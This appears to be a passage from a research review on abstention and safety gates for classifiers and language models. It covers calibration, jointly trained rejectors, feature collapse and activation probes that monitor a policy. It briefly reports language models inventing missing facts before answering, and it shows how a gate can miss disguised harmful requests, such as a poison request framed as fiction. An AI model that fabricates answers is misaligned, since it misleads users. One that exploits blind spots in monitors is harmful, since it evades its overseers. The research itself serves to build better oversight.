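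Ranking error is still useful to gate designers because it measures how much a better gate could improve performance without changing the policy.

Their experiments suggest that several of these causes matter in practice. They tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 language model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The larger model was more accurate than the smaller one (74.5% versus 59.6%) and had a smaller average gap (0.082 versus 0.107). For the smaller model, the gap was only 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions but 0.316 on the "noisiest" quarter. They attribute this difference to Bayes noise, but they sorted the questions by how far humans and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter may include hard questions with clear answers.

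To study distribution shift, the researchers corrupted photographs with blur, noise and simulated weather, and separately tested a cancer detector on images from a different hospital. As the shift became more severe, the gap grew and the classifiers made wrong predictions with high confidence.

### Why recalibration does not reorder the inputs

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Developers often correct an overconfident model after training by passing its scores through a function fitted on labelled examples. If the function is strictly increasing, it preserves the order of the scores, so the gate accepts exactly the same inputs at each level of coverage and the risk-coverage curve does not change. In the ten-input example, such a function might lower the top-ranked wrong answer's score from 0.99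 to 0.85, but that answer would still rank first.

Recalibration does help with Chow's rule, which compares the score with a fixed number. It can move the threshold to a better trade-off between coverage and error, but it cannot lower the error rate at a given coverage.

Temperature scaling, the most common method, is a partial exception. It divides all the logits by one constant T before the softmax, which can change how inputs rank by confidence only when there are three or more classes. Rabanser and Papernot compare an input with logits (−2, −3, −3) to one with logits (0, −0.1, −3). At T = 1 the confidence scores are 0.576 and 0.512, so the gate ranks the first input higher. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, and the order reverses. They argue that such swaps are rare.

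Rabanser (2025), in the thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, reports how much four methods helped on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Calibration error here is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, and the gap is an average over all levels of coverage:

| Method | Gap, small network | Calibration error, small network | Gap, large network | Calibration error, large network |
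|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the small network's calibration error but left its gap nearly unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts uncertain labels during training and adds a "no answer" class, helped a little.

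The ensemble, which averages the outputs of five networks trained from different random starting weights, reduced the gap by 24% for the small network and 16% for the large one. This is some evidence that separate weights improve a gate, but the ensemble also changes the answers, so the improvement does not come from the gate alone. Most of the gap may have remained because the five networks learned from the same data and the same images were hard for all of them. Switching from the small network to the large one reduced the gap more than any of these methods did.

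Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether the network's features contained information about its errors that its confidence score did not capture. They trained a small second network on those features to predict the main network's mistakes. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, the small network's advantage over the confidence score grew substantially during training, while on the easier CIFAR-10 it barely changed. A trained rejector that uses the policy's features could therefore sometimes do better than softmax response, even though it shares the policy's backbone.

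### Do language models use their own confidence?

A language model can abstain by writing that it does not know, without a separate threshold. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, examined whether this choice depends on the model's confidence. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it assigned to its answer. They then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option.

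GPT-4o's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90. Of the factors tested, it was also the best predictor of abstention, far better than question difficulty. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. Under Chow's rule, that threshold would be appropriate if abstaining were 23% as bad as answering wrongly.

But the model made poor use of this signal. Without the option to abstain, it got 63.7% of questions right. With the option, it abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right. It answered 13.4% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 15.8% if it had abstained equally often at random. If the AUROC of 0.90 held for these questions, a strict threshold on the confidence score would have given at least 81% accuracy on the same number of answers. Any lower accuracy would require more pairs in which a wrong answer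 outscores a right one than that AUROC allows.

The prompt may explain part of the shortfall. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one, so the model may have abstained for reasons other than doubt about its answer.

Kumaran and colleagues then changed the confidence signal directly in Gemma 3 27B. They computed the difference between the model's average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted that difference while the model was running. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the answered questions fell much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. Anything that inflates this signal could therefore prevent most abstentions without making the answers more reliable.

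### Benchmarks of abstention

*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), is the broadest test of abstention by language models. It draws more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others omit a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. The main measure is the share of these questions on which the model abstains. Asking for clarification or pointing out the problem counts as abstaining. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

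Results for the 20 models ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost no abstention on a set of medical questions with missing details. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. The larger Gemma model did have a smaller gap, but that study measured something different. A larger model may order its answers to ordinary questions better and still fail to notice that a question has no answer.

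Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. The two reasoning models they compared with their original versions abstained 24% less on average. The decline extended to mathematics and science, the subjects covered by their reasoning training. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information.

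Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the reward used in training causes poor abstention. Chow's rule shows why this is plausible. If a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, then c = 1, the threshold 1 − c is 0, and the best strategy is always to guess. *Twin Worlds* (2026) similarly attributes poor abstention to training that aims for high benchmark scores instead of teaching models to recognise their limits. Instructions can partly counteract this. A system prompt that described when to abstain increased abstention in both kinds of model, without many more unnecessary refusals.

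AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, but some of its findings recur in newer ones. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading vision-language models on 6,069 pairs of an image and a robot instruction, to see whether they would decline when they should. They abstained in 41.3% of cases where the object in the instruction was missing from the image, but in only 2.6% of cases where the instruction could refer to several objects. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, model size had little effect, and more reasoning again reduced abstention. Robot instructions are a narrow test, and models released since may do better.

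*PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that do not exist, and finds that how they respond predicts well how they handle rare real concepts. This helps developers test a gate, because they can invent as many concepts as they need, while rare real ones are harder to collect.

Reasoning training does not have to discourage abstention. *EARS* (2026) describes Abstain-R1, a method that uses reinforcement learning to reward models for abstaining on underspecified requests and asking a suitable follow-up question. Many models may already have the information they need to decide when to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, even when they answer both.

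## Should the abstention rule be trained with the predictor or apart from it?

A policy's features sometimes contain information about its errors that its confidence score leaves out. Developers can use that information by training an abstention rule on examples of the policy's right and wrong answers. Researchers who study abstention call the policy a predictor and the learned rule a rejector. Developers have to choose how much of the network the two share and whether to train them at the same time.

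### Separated, dependent and integrated rejectors

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish three types of gate, each with a different decision function. Let h(x) be the predictor's answer to input x, and let r be the rejector's score. The system abstains when r is zero or less.

- With a separated rejector, the system abstains if r(x) ≤ 0 and otherwise returns h(x).
- With a dependent rejector, the score also draws on the predictor, so the system abstains if r(x, h) ≤ 0 and otherwise returns h(x). Softmax response is of this kind, with r equal to the largest softmax output minus a threshold.
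- An integrated model abstains if its rejecting part gives m_r(x) ≤ 0, and otherwise its predicting part returns m_h(x).

Hendrickx and colleagues warn that a separated rejector often performs poorly because it cannot learn from the predictor's mistakes. It can still recognise novel inputs, because this requires only a model of the training inputs. But predictors also fail on inputs that resemble the training data, for example when two classes overlap or the predictor is too simple for the task. To catch these failures, a separated rejector would have to reproduce the predictor's behaviour without access to it.

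A rejector with its own weights can still learn from the predictor's mistakes. Hendrickx and colleagues cite a system by Asif and Minhas with two separate neural networks, trained together on a single loss function that penalises both wrong answers and wrong rejections. In use, the rejector receives only the input, but it can recognise inputs similar to those the predictor got wrong in training.

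A rejector that sees only the input also cannot distinguish between different answers to the same question, and a language model policy may answer differently each time. If seven of ten sampled answers are right, the rejector must accept all ten or reject all ten. To reject only the three wrong ones, it must also read each answer or the activations that produced it.

Most developers train the predictor first and then fit a rejector to it, which lets them add a rejector to an existing model. The drawback is that the predictor learns from every example, including those the system will later reject. Training both at once lets developers fit the predictor mainly to the inputs it will have to answer. But this takes more computation and needs an algorithm designed for the particular predictor and rejector, and changing the rejection rate can mean training both again.

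### When the predictor's own score is the wrong guide

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, propose learning the predictor h and the rejector r together, as two different functions. Their method aims to minimise the average of the following loss:

loss = 1 if r(x) > 0 and h(x) is wrong; c if r(x) ≤ 0; 0 otherwise

If the predictor's score is the true posterior, a threshold on that score minimises the loss, where c is the penalty for abstaining, as in Chow's rule. But developers choose predictors from a restricted class, such as all straight-line boundaries, and the score of the best predictor in that class may rank inputs badly. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) notes that abstaining by confidence is generally suboptimal unless the predictor is the best possible classifier.

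An invented example shows how this can happen. Each input is a number x, spread evenly between 0 and 5. Every input above 2 is positive. Below 2, 40% of inputs are positive and the rest are negative, with no way to tell them apart. The predictor can only compare x with a cutoff, and its confidence is the distance between x and that cutoff. The best cutoff is 2, which gives no errors above 2 and a 40% error rate below it, or 16% overall. Abstaining incurs a loss of 0.2.

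| Rule | Inputs rejected | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never abstain | None | 0.16 |
| Abstain if x is within 1 of the cutoff | 1 to 3 | 0.16 |
| Abstain if x is within 2 of the cutoff | 0 to 4 | 0.16 |
| Separate rejector, r(x) = x − 2 | 0 to 2 | 0.08 |

No threshold on the predictor's confidence does better than never abstaining. The unreliable inputs all lie on one side of the predictor's cutoff, but a confidence threshold rejects equal strips on both sides. Rejecting an unreliable input lowers the loss by 0.2 on average, and rejecting the reliable input opposite it raises the loss by 0.2. A rejector with its own function can reject only the unreliable side, which halves the loss.

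This rejector uses the same number x as the predictor. The example therefore supports giving the rejector a different function, which a second head on the same features could provide, but it does not support building a second backbone.

Joint training allows another solution in this example. If the developer moves the predictor's cutoff to 1 and abstains whenever x is within 1 of it, the system rejects exactly the inputs from 0 to 2, and the loss is again 0.08. A developer who trained the predictor first would not find this solution, because a predictor that has to answer every input makes errors on 20% of them with a cutoff of 1, compared with 16% with a cutoff of 2.

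The loss is hard to minimise directly because it jumps between values as h and r change. Cortes and colleagues replaced it with smoother functions and used them to train kernel methods, which classify inputs by their similarity to training examples. They report a notable improvement over the best existing confidence-based algorithm. In *Boosting with Abstention*, they applied the idea to boosting, which builds a strong classifier out of many weak ones. Each round of their algorithm adds a pair of functions, one to predict and one to abstain.

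These methods handled two classes, and researchers initially struggled to design suitable smooth losses for more. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* credits later work with solving that problem. But the theory shows only that a separate function can help. A deep network is far more flexible than a single cutoff, so its own score may already give close to the best available ranking. Experiments are needed to show how much a separate function could improve on it.

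### SelectiveNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, built the best-known neural network with an integrated rejector. A shared body turns each image into features, and three heads read them:

1. The prediction head f gives the answer.
2. The selection head g gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network abstains if this number is too low.
3. The auxiliary head learns the same task as the prediction head. The developer discards it after training.

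The developer chooses a target coverage C before training. The loss for the first two heads is

Σ ℓ(x) g(x) / Σ g(x) + λ × max(0, C − coverage)²

where ℓ(x) is the prediction head's loss on one example, coverage is the average of g(x), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is the average loss on accepted examples. The network could reduce it by rejecting nearly everything, so the second term penalises coverage below the target.

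Suppose a batch contains four examples with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.0, and the target coverage is 80%. If the selection head accepts all four, the loss is 0.575. If it rejects the last one, the average falls to 0.1 and coverage drops to 75%. With λ = 32, the value Geifman and El-Yaniv used, the penalty for low coverage is 32 × 0.05² = 0.08. The total is 0.18, which is lower than 0.575, so training favours rejecting the last example.

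The prediction head now learns nothing from the rejected example. This is risky early in training, because the network may settle on the wrong examples before it has learned useful features. The auxiliary head prevents this by training on every example with an ordinary loss, so the shared body also learns from all of them. The two losses have equal weight.

Coverage on new images can still differ from the target. A network trained for 75% coverage on CIFAR-10 answered 80% of the test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this by choosing a threshold for g on a separate set of images, which did not need labels. They then compared SelectiveNet with softmax response on a conventionally trained network that had the same body:

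| Coverage on CIFAR-10 | Softmax response, error rate | SelectiveNet, error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% |

At 80% coverage, the network classifies 8,000 of the 10,000 test images. SelectiveNet made about 69 errors at this coverage, 18% fewer than softmax response, which made about 84. But SelectiveNet needed a separate training run for each level of coverage.

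#### Where the gain came from

SelectiveNet adds a trained selection head to the conventional network, and its training also changes the body and the prediction head. Feng and colleagues later separated these two effects in *Towards Better Selective Classification* by training the network in the same way, then ignoring the selection head and ranking inputs by the prediction head's softmax output. This ranking gave lower error rates than the selection head's ranking at every level of coverage and on every dataset they tested, without extra computation.

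Both rankings came from the same trained network, so only the choice of which answers to accept differed. The selection head therefore cannot explain SelectiveNet's advantage over a conventional network. That advantage must have come from training, which produced a better classifier or a more informative softmax output.

The head's weakness may come from the loss function, which only requires the head to accept enough examples with low losses, not to rank them precisely. Softmax outputs reflect finer differences between inputs.

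The result also limits what developers can gain by adding a gate to a finished policy. If joint training helps by changing the policy itself, a new head on the old features will not provide the same benefit.

### ConfidNet and a partly separate backbone

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a rejector, ConfidNet, afterwards. ConfidNet estimates the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. If the classifier gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.2, its softmax confidence is 0.7 whichever animal is in the picture, but the true-class probability is 0.7 for a cat and 0.2 for a dog. The true-class probability therefore separates right answers from wrong ones much better. With K classes, the answer must be right if the true-class probability is above 0.5 and wrong if it is below 1/K.

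Nobody knows the true class of a new image, so ConfidNet has to predict this probability. The researchers trained it in two stages:

1. They froze the classifier and attached a small network of five layers to its next-to-last layer. They trained only these new layers, using the squared difference between the prediction and the actual true-class probability as the loss.
2. They then made a copy of the classifier's backbone and fine-tuned the copy together with the new layers. The classifier kept its original backbone, so its answers stayed the same.

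In the first stage, the gate shares the classifier's features. In the second, it has its own backbone, initialized with the classifier's weights. Comparing the two stages therefore directly tests partial separation.

A follow-up by the same group, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), repeated the test. Both papers use the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well each score identifies the classifier's errors. Precision is the share of rejected answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are rejected. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. A random ranking would have an area roughly equal to the classifier's error rate, and a perfect one would have an area of 100%.

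| Dataset and paper | Softmax response | Shared, frozen features | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 2019 | 35.05% | 43.94% | 45.89% |
| MNIST digits, 2020 | 36.08% | 44.54% | 45.45% |
| CIFAR-100, 2019 | 71.99% | 72.68% | 73.68% |
| CIFAR-100, 2020 | 71.30% | 71.30% | 73.55% |

Giving the gate its own copy of the backbone added between 0.9 and 2.3 percentage points. On MNIST, the head on shared features already supplied more than 80% of the total improvement over softmax response. On CIFAR-100, it supplied about two fifths in the first paper and none in the second. The second paper states that the frozen version already improves significantly on the baselines, but its CIFAR-100 figures do not support this.

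The MNIST difference is hard to distinguish from chance. In the 2020 experiments, the fine-tuned version's score had a standard deviation of 3.75 points over five runs, several times the gain from fine-tuning. The CIFAR-100 result is more reliable, with a gain of 2.25 points and a standard deviation of 0.57.

Separation may not be the cause even there. The second stage gave the gate many more adjustable weights and a second round of training. The researchers also lowered the learning rate to keep the copy close to the original, so the copy may have retained many of the classifier's blind spots. To measure the effect of separation, they would have needed a third gate with the same architecture whose backbone started from different random weights.

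The copy also doubles the computation for each image, which removes the main saving from sharing. It still predicted failures better than an ensemble of two classifiers. For a developer willing to run two networks, this favours training the second to find the first one's errors rather than to do the same task.

#### The shortage of errors

A rejector trained after the predictor needs examples of the predictor's errors, but an accurate predictor makes few errors on its own training data. On CIFAR-100, one classifier got 95.56% of its training images right but only 65.96% of a validation set. Errors were therefore rarer in training than in use, and they may also have been of a different kind.

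One possible remedy is to train ConfidNet on images that the classifier has not seen. Doing this with 10% of the data raised the score slightly on CIFAR-100, from 73.55% to 73.82%. On MNIST it lowered the score from 45.45% to 31.90%, because a small validation set contains very few errors when the classifier is almost always right.

The true-class probability helps with this shortage of errors because it gives the rejector a graded target even when the answer is right. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet to predict whether each answer was right instead, its score on CIFAR-10 fell from 49.94% to 47.95%. A developer who trains a gate on a policy's rare safety failures faces a similar shortage, and may also benefit from a target that records how close the policy came to failing.

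### A comparison of 18 methods

In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) tested 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets. Earlier studies had compared at most seven methods on at most ten datasets. They measured each method's relative error, which is its error rate on accepted inputs divided by the error rate of always guessing the most common class. A relative error of 0.4 means the method makes 40% as many mistakes as always guessing that class would on the same inputs.

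The two best methods on average were softmax response on an ordinary network and an ensemble that averaged the softmax confidence of several networks. Neither had a trained rejector. The table compares them with REG, which trains a classifier on half of the data and a model of the classifier's errors on the other half.

| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% coverage | More classes, 99% coverage | More classes, 70% coverage |
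|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Ensemble with softmax response | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| REG | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

On tasks with more than two classes, REG could reject almost a third of the inputs without reducing its relative error. But this is weak evidence against separate training, because REG's classifier also had only half the data to learn from. Joint training did not guarantee a good result either. Deep Gamblers, which trains a single network with an extra "abstain" class, was the worst method on two-class tasks, with relative errors of 0.615 and 0.564.

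SelectiveNet and ConfidNet both had higher average errors than plain softmax response, as did SelectiveNet with softmax ranking, the variant that Feng and colleagues had recommended. SelectiveNet's training therefore did not produce a consistently better classifier across this wider range of tasks. The benchmark may slightly understate SelectiveNet's performance, because Pugnana and colleagues tuned its settings at only three of the seven coverage levels.

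Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Depending on coverage and the type of task, the top group contained between 8 and 14 methods that did not differ significantly from one another. The ensemble always ranked first, but it requires several networks, and on two-class tasks it performed almost the same as softmax response.

The choice of method mattered more when the researchers fixed a strict error target and maximised coverage. With a target of one tenth of the crude strategy's error rate, the best method answered 56% of inputs on average and REG answered about 16%. The best method was again a form of softmax response. It sets its threshold by cross-validation, so all the data can be used for training.

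SelectiveNet also had the less visible weakness of abstaining disproportionately often on rare classes. Pugnana and colleagues tested it on seven datasets with a rare class. At 70% coverage, that class's share of the accepted inputs was only 0.375 times its share of all inputs. Eleven of the 18 methods tested fell below 0.5, so joint training is not the only cause, but SelectiveNet was one of the two worst. A hospital system with such a gate would mostly answer for common conditions and leave the rare ones to doctors.

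In a more recent comparison by Rabanser and Papernot, an error-predicting network improved on the confidence scores of conventionally trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, but not on those of an ensemble of five. This suggests that averaging separate networks provides some of the same information as a trained head on shared features.

They conclude that a gate is effectively optimal whenever such a head cannot improve it. That conclusion is too strong, because the head may also fail when the features lack the necessary information.

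### Learning to defer

When a system abstains, it often passes the input to an expert, which can be a person or a second model. Learning to defer replaces the fixed cost c with the expert's chance of error on input x, so the system should defer whenever the expert is less likely than the predictor to be wrong. One approach, which *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) attributes to Mozannar and Sontag, adds an extra label to the classifier's classes, and the system defers when that label gets the highest score. The predictor and rejector are then one network, and developers train both at once.

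An invented example shows when joint training helps. A hospital receives equal numbers of type A and type B scans. A radiologist misreads 2% of type A and 20% of type B. A small model trained on all scans misreads 10% of each type, while one trained mainly on type B misreads 40% of type A and 5% of type B.

| Training | Model's error rate without deferral | System's error rate with type A deferred |
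|---|---|---|
| Predictor first, on all scans | 10% | 6% |
| Jointly, with a focus on type B | 22.5% | 3.5% |

Both systems send type A scans to the radiologist. Joint training does better because the model doesn't use its limited capacity on scans it will never have to read. This shifts the model's errors to inputs where the safeguard is strong, producing the negative covariance that designers of redundant systems hope for.

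The advantage depends on the model's limited capacity, because a model large enough to learn both types equally well would gain little from ignoring one of them. The jointly trained model is also more dangerous if the safeguard fails. If the radiologist were unavailable and the hospital used the model for every scan, it would misread 22.5% of them, more than twice as many as the model trained on its own.

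## What can a gate not see when it reads the policy's own features?

A head or probe can use information that the policy's confidence score leaves out, but not information that the policy's features have lost. Let φ(x) be the features the backbone computes from input x. A gate that reads only those features computes some function g(φ(x)), so it gives the same score to any two inputs with the same features, regardless of the head's size or the number of training examples.

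Suppose that 1,000 different inputs all have the same features, and that 50 of them are dangerous. The gate can pass them all, stop them all or choose at random:

| Gate's rule | Dangerous inputs passed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every input | 50 | 0 |
| Stop each input with a 20% chance | 40 on average | 190 on average |
| Stop every input | 0 | 950 |

The gate raises 19 false alarms for each additional dangerous input it stops, because there are 19 harmless inputs for every dangerous one. It should stop everything if missing a dangerous input is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and pass everything if it is less than 19 times as bad. Choosing at random never beats the better of these two rules.

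The policy's head reads the same features, so it also treats the 1,000 inputs alike. If its answer is fine for the 950 and harmful for the 50, the policy fails on the 50 inputs that the gate cannot distinguish from the rest.

This limit does not apply to a gate with its own encoder, which computes separate features from the original input. Such a gate can tell the 50 from the 950 if its encoder represents a difference between them. It will have its own blind spots, but they may differ from the policy's. Reading an earlier layer of the policy can also help, since later layers can lose information but cannot recover it. For the same reason, a gate built from a retrained copy of the policy's last layers is limited only by what the shared earlier layers have lost.

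### Why training discards information

Feature collapse occurs when a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a network trained to separate two clusters of points in a plane. The network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and the features of a point far from both clusters fell among those of one cluster. A gate that measured distance from the training data in feature space would have accepted that point as familiar.

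Training causes collapse because it rewards only the distinctions that the task needs. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, make this precise by assuming that training minimises

I(x; z) − β × I(z; y)

Here x is the input, z the features and y the correct label. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favours compact features, the second favours features that predict the label, and β sets the balance. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help predict the disease, and encoding that fact would only make the features less compact. Yang and colleagues prove that the best features under this formula contain no information about the kind of image, so a gate reading them could not tell an X-ray from a street sign.

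Real training does not follow the formula exactly, and the paper acknowledges that compression may be incomplete in practice. Its experiments measure how much a gate can still recover. One experiment used a classifier trained on some types of colon tissue and tested several gates on two kinds of unfamiliar image. Each gate's threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images.

| Gate | Other kinds of image accepted | New tissue types accepted |
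|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 53.0% | 59.1% |
| ReAct, which clips large activations | 61.2% | 39.0% |
| Distance from each class in the classifier's features | 12.5% | 40.8% |
| Distance from training images in a separate encoder's features | 0.0% | 67.4% |
| Separate encoder first, then ReAct | 0.7% | 40.6% |

The separate encoder was DINOv2, a model pretrained on a broad range of images. With DINOv2 added, ReAct accepted almost no images of other kinds, such as handwritten digits and street numbers. The addition did not help ReAct reject new tissue types, and DINOv2 alone was the worst gate for them because it wasn't trained to tell tissues apart.

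Lost information explains only part of the failure. ReAct accepted 61.2% of the other images, while the class-distance gate, using the same classifier, accepted only 12.5%. The classifier therefore still held much of the information needed to reject these images, but ReAct failed to use it.

A cleaner comparison uses the same distance-based method on DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning for a narrow task. Averaged over ten datasets, the gate accepted 0.9% of images from other domains with the original features and 25.4% with the fine-tuned ones. But fine-tuning improved detection of new classes within the task's domain, where acceptance fell from 79.7% to 61.9%.

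Long training can also merge the features of inputs within a class. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge towards a single point. This brings a real classifier close to the invented case of 1,000 inputs with the same features. If the task causes the collapse, a twin model trained on the same data from different starting weights would probably lose the same information. Separate weights would then help little unless the gate's encoder was also trained differently.

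### Missing information and unused information

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs from its features. The features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, because the classifier had never needed to distinguish them. A distance-based gate had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

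Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to find out how much of this problem a better gate could solve. A gate in use would not normally have examples of the unfamiliar images to train on. On a hard test with ImageNet photographs, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 short of perfect even with the largest DINOv2 model. They call this shortfall irreducible, but that is too strong, because a non-linear gate might separate images that a linear one cannot.

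They also found a large gap between this classifier and ordinary gates. Restricting a distance-based gate to the most useful feature dimensions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best dimensions depended on the kind of unfamiliar image, and choosing them for one kind worsened detection of others. A gate's designers therefore have to know roughly what kind of unfamiliar image to look for, even if the features contain the information needed to detect it.

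Training on examples helps only partly. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave a classifier of keyboards and porcupines an extra "other" class containing cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice. A gate trained on known dangers may similarly miss dangers that look more like harmless inputs.

Some measured failures come from the test itself. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) finds a similar gap between what features contain and what gates detect, but it also reports a benchmark that wrongly included a training class among the unfamiliar images. Correcting this error raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

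### The bi-Lipschitz remedy

From 2020 onwards, several groups tried to prevent collapse by making the backbone preserve distances. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, state the condition for any two inputs x₁ and x₂ as

K_L × d_I(x₁, x₂) ≤ d_F(φ(x₁), φ(x₂)) ≤ K_U × d_I(x₁, x₂)

where d_I is the distance between the inputs, d_F is the distance between their features, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. Mathematicians call a function with this property bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound prevents different inputs from having the same features. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a huge change in the features, which would make the policy unreliable.

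A common way to approximate this condition combines residual connections with spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + r(x), where r is the learned transformation. Spectral normalisation limits how much the weights in r can stretch the distance between two inputs. If r stretches distances by at most a factor L < 1, the whole layer multiplies them by between 1 − L and 1 + L, so it cannot map two different inputs to the same output.

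However, the guarantee weakens with depth. With L = 0.5 and 20 layers, the lower bound is 0.5²⁰, or about one millionth, of the original distance, so two inputs could satisfy it and still be too close for a gate to separate.

#### Evidence from image classifiers

Early results were promising. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on CIFAR-10, each with and without the constraint, and tested whether they could recognise photographs of street numbers as unfamiliar. AUROC rose from 0.498 without the constraint to 0.959 with it for one kind, and from 0.876 to 0.958 for the other. But the constrained and unconstrained versions also had different network designs, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement.

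Mukhoti and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the features of a single constrained network. On the same task of detecting unfamiliar images, the model had an AUROC of 0.979, about the same as an ensemble of five networks (0.977) and higher than an ordinary network's softmax output (0.944).

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting the policy's mistakes. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) tested how well several methods separated right from wrong answers on corrupted photographs. Mukhoti and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.673, compared with 0.782 for plain softmax and 0.850 for an ensemble. In a driving simulator with changing light and weather, it scored 0.467, worse than chance, while softmax scored 0.854.

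The method's designers meant the feature score to measure unfamiliarity and used a separate softmax score for ambiguous inputs, so this test is harsh, but it is still the relevant one for a gate that has to catch errors. Another constrained method, which computed uncertainty from the network's predictions, scored 0.833 on the corrupted photographs. Distance-preserving features can therefore support a useful gate, but distance alone is a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

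Postels and colleagues also found that strengthening the distance constraint did not reliably improve either kind of detection. They suspect that the usual measure of distance means little for images. Moving an object slightly can change thousands of pixels, while a small lesion that alters a diagnosis may change only a few.

In a later study, *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) found that bi-Lipschitz constraints can also harm the policy. They confirmed that the constraints reduce collapse, and attributed most of the effect to the residual connections. The constraints improved detection of unfamiliar images on simple tasks, but not significantly on harder ones such as CIFAR-100 and tissue scans. The constraints also made classifiers less accurate when conditions changed. For example, a network that has to preserve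 colour may do worse on coloured digits after training on ordinary ones.

Discarding colour helps the policy generalise but leaves the gate unable to notice a change in colour. A separate encoder avoids this conflict because the gate can keep information that would distract the policy. Broader training may also reduce the conflict. When Charpentier and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet, the detection score for one of the methods they tested rose from about 80 to 90 out of 100.

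### When the features contain what the policy does not use

A gate that shares a backbone with the policy can still catch requests the policy misses, because it may read a feature that the policy's head does not use. Suppose the backbone describes each request by two numbers, its bluntness and its danger. The policy's head reads only bluntness and refuses requests that score above 0.5, while the gate is a probe that reads only danger and stops requests that score above 0.5.

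| Request | Bluntness | Danger | Policy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bread recipe | 0.1 | 0.1 | Answers | Passes |
| A direct request for a poison recipe | 0.9 | 0.9 | Refuses | Stops |
| The poison request, framed as a scene in a novel | 0.1 | 0.8 | Answers | Stops |
| How to kill a frozen computer program | 0.8 | 0.1 | Refuses | Passes |

The probe gets the last two requests right even though the policy gets both wrong. They share every layer of the backbone but fail on different inputs. Probes that look for factual errors in a model's hidden states, and the activation monitors that companies have deployed, also depend on being able to be right on inputs the model gets wrong.

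The probe's training data determine whether it learns the useful feature. If its designers trained it only on the bread recipe and the direct poison request, bluntness would predict danger perfectly. The probe might then average the two features, giving the disguised poison request a score of 0.45 and letting it through. Designers can prevent this by including examples the policy gets wrong.

#### Harmfulness and refusal in language models

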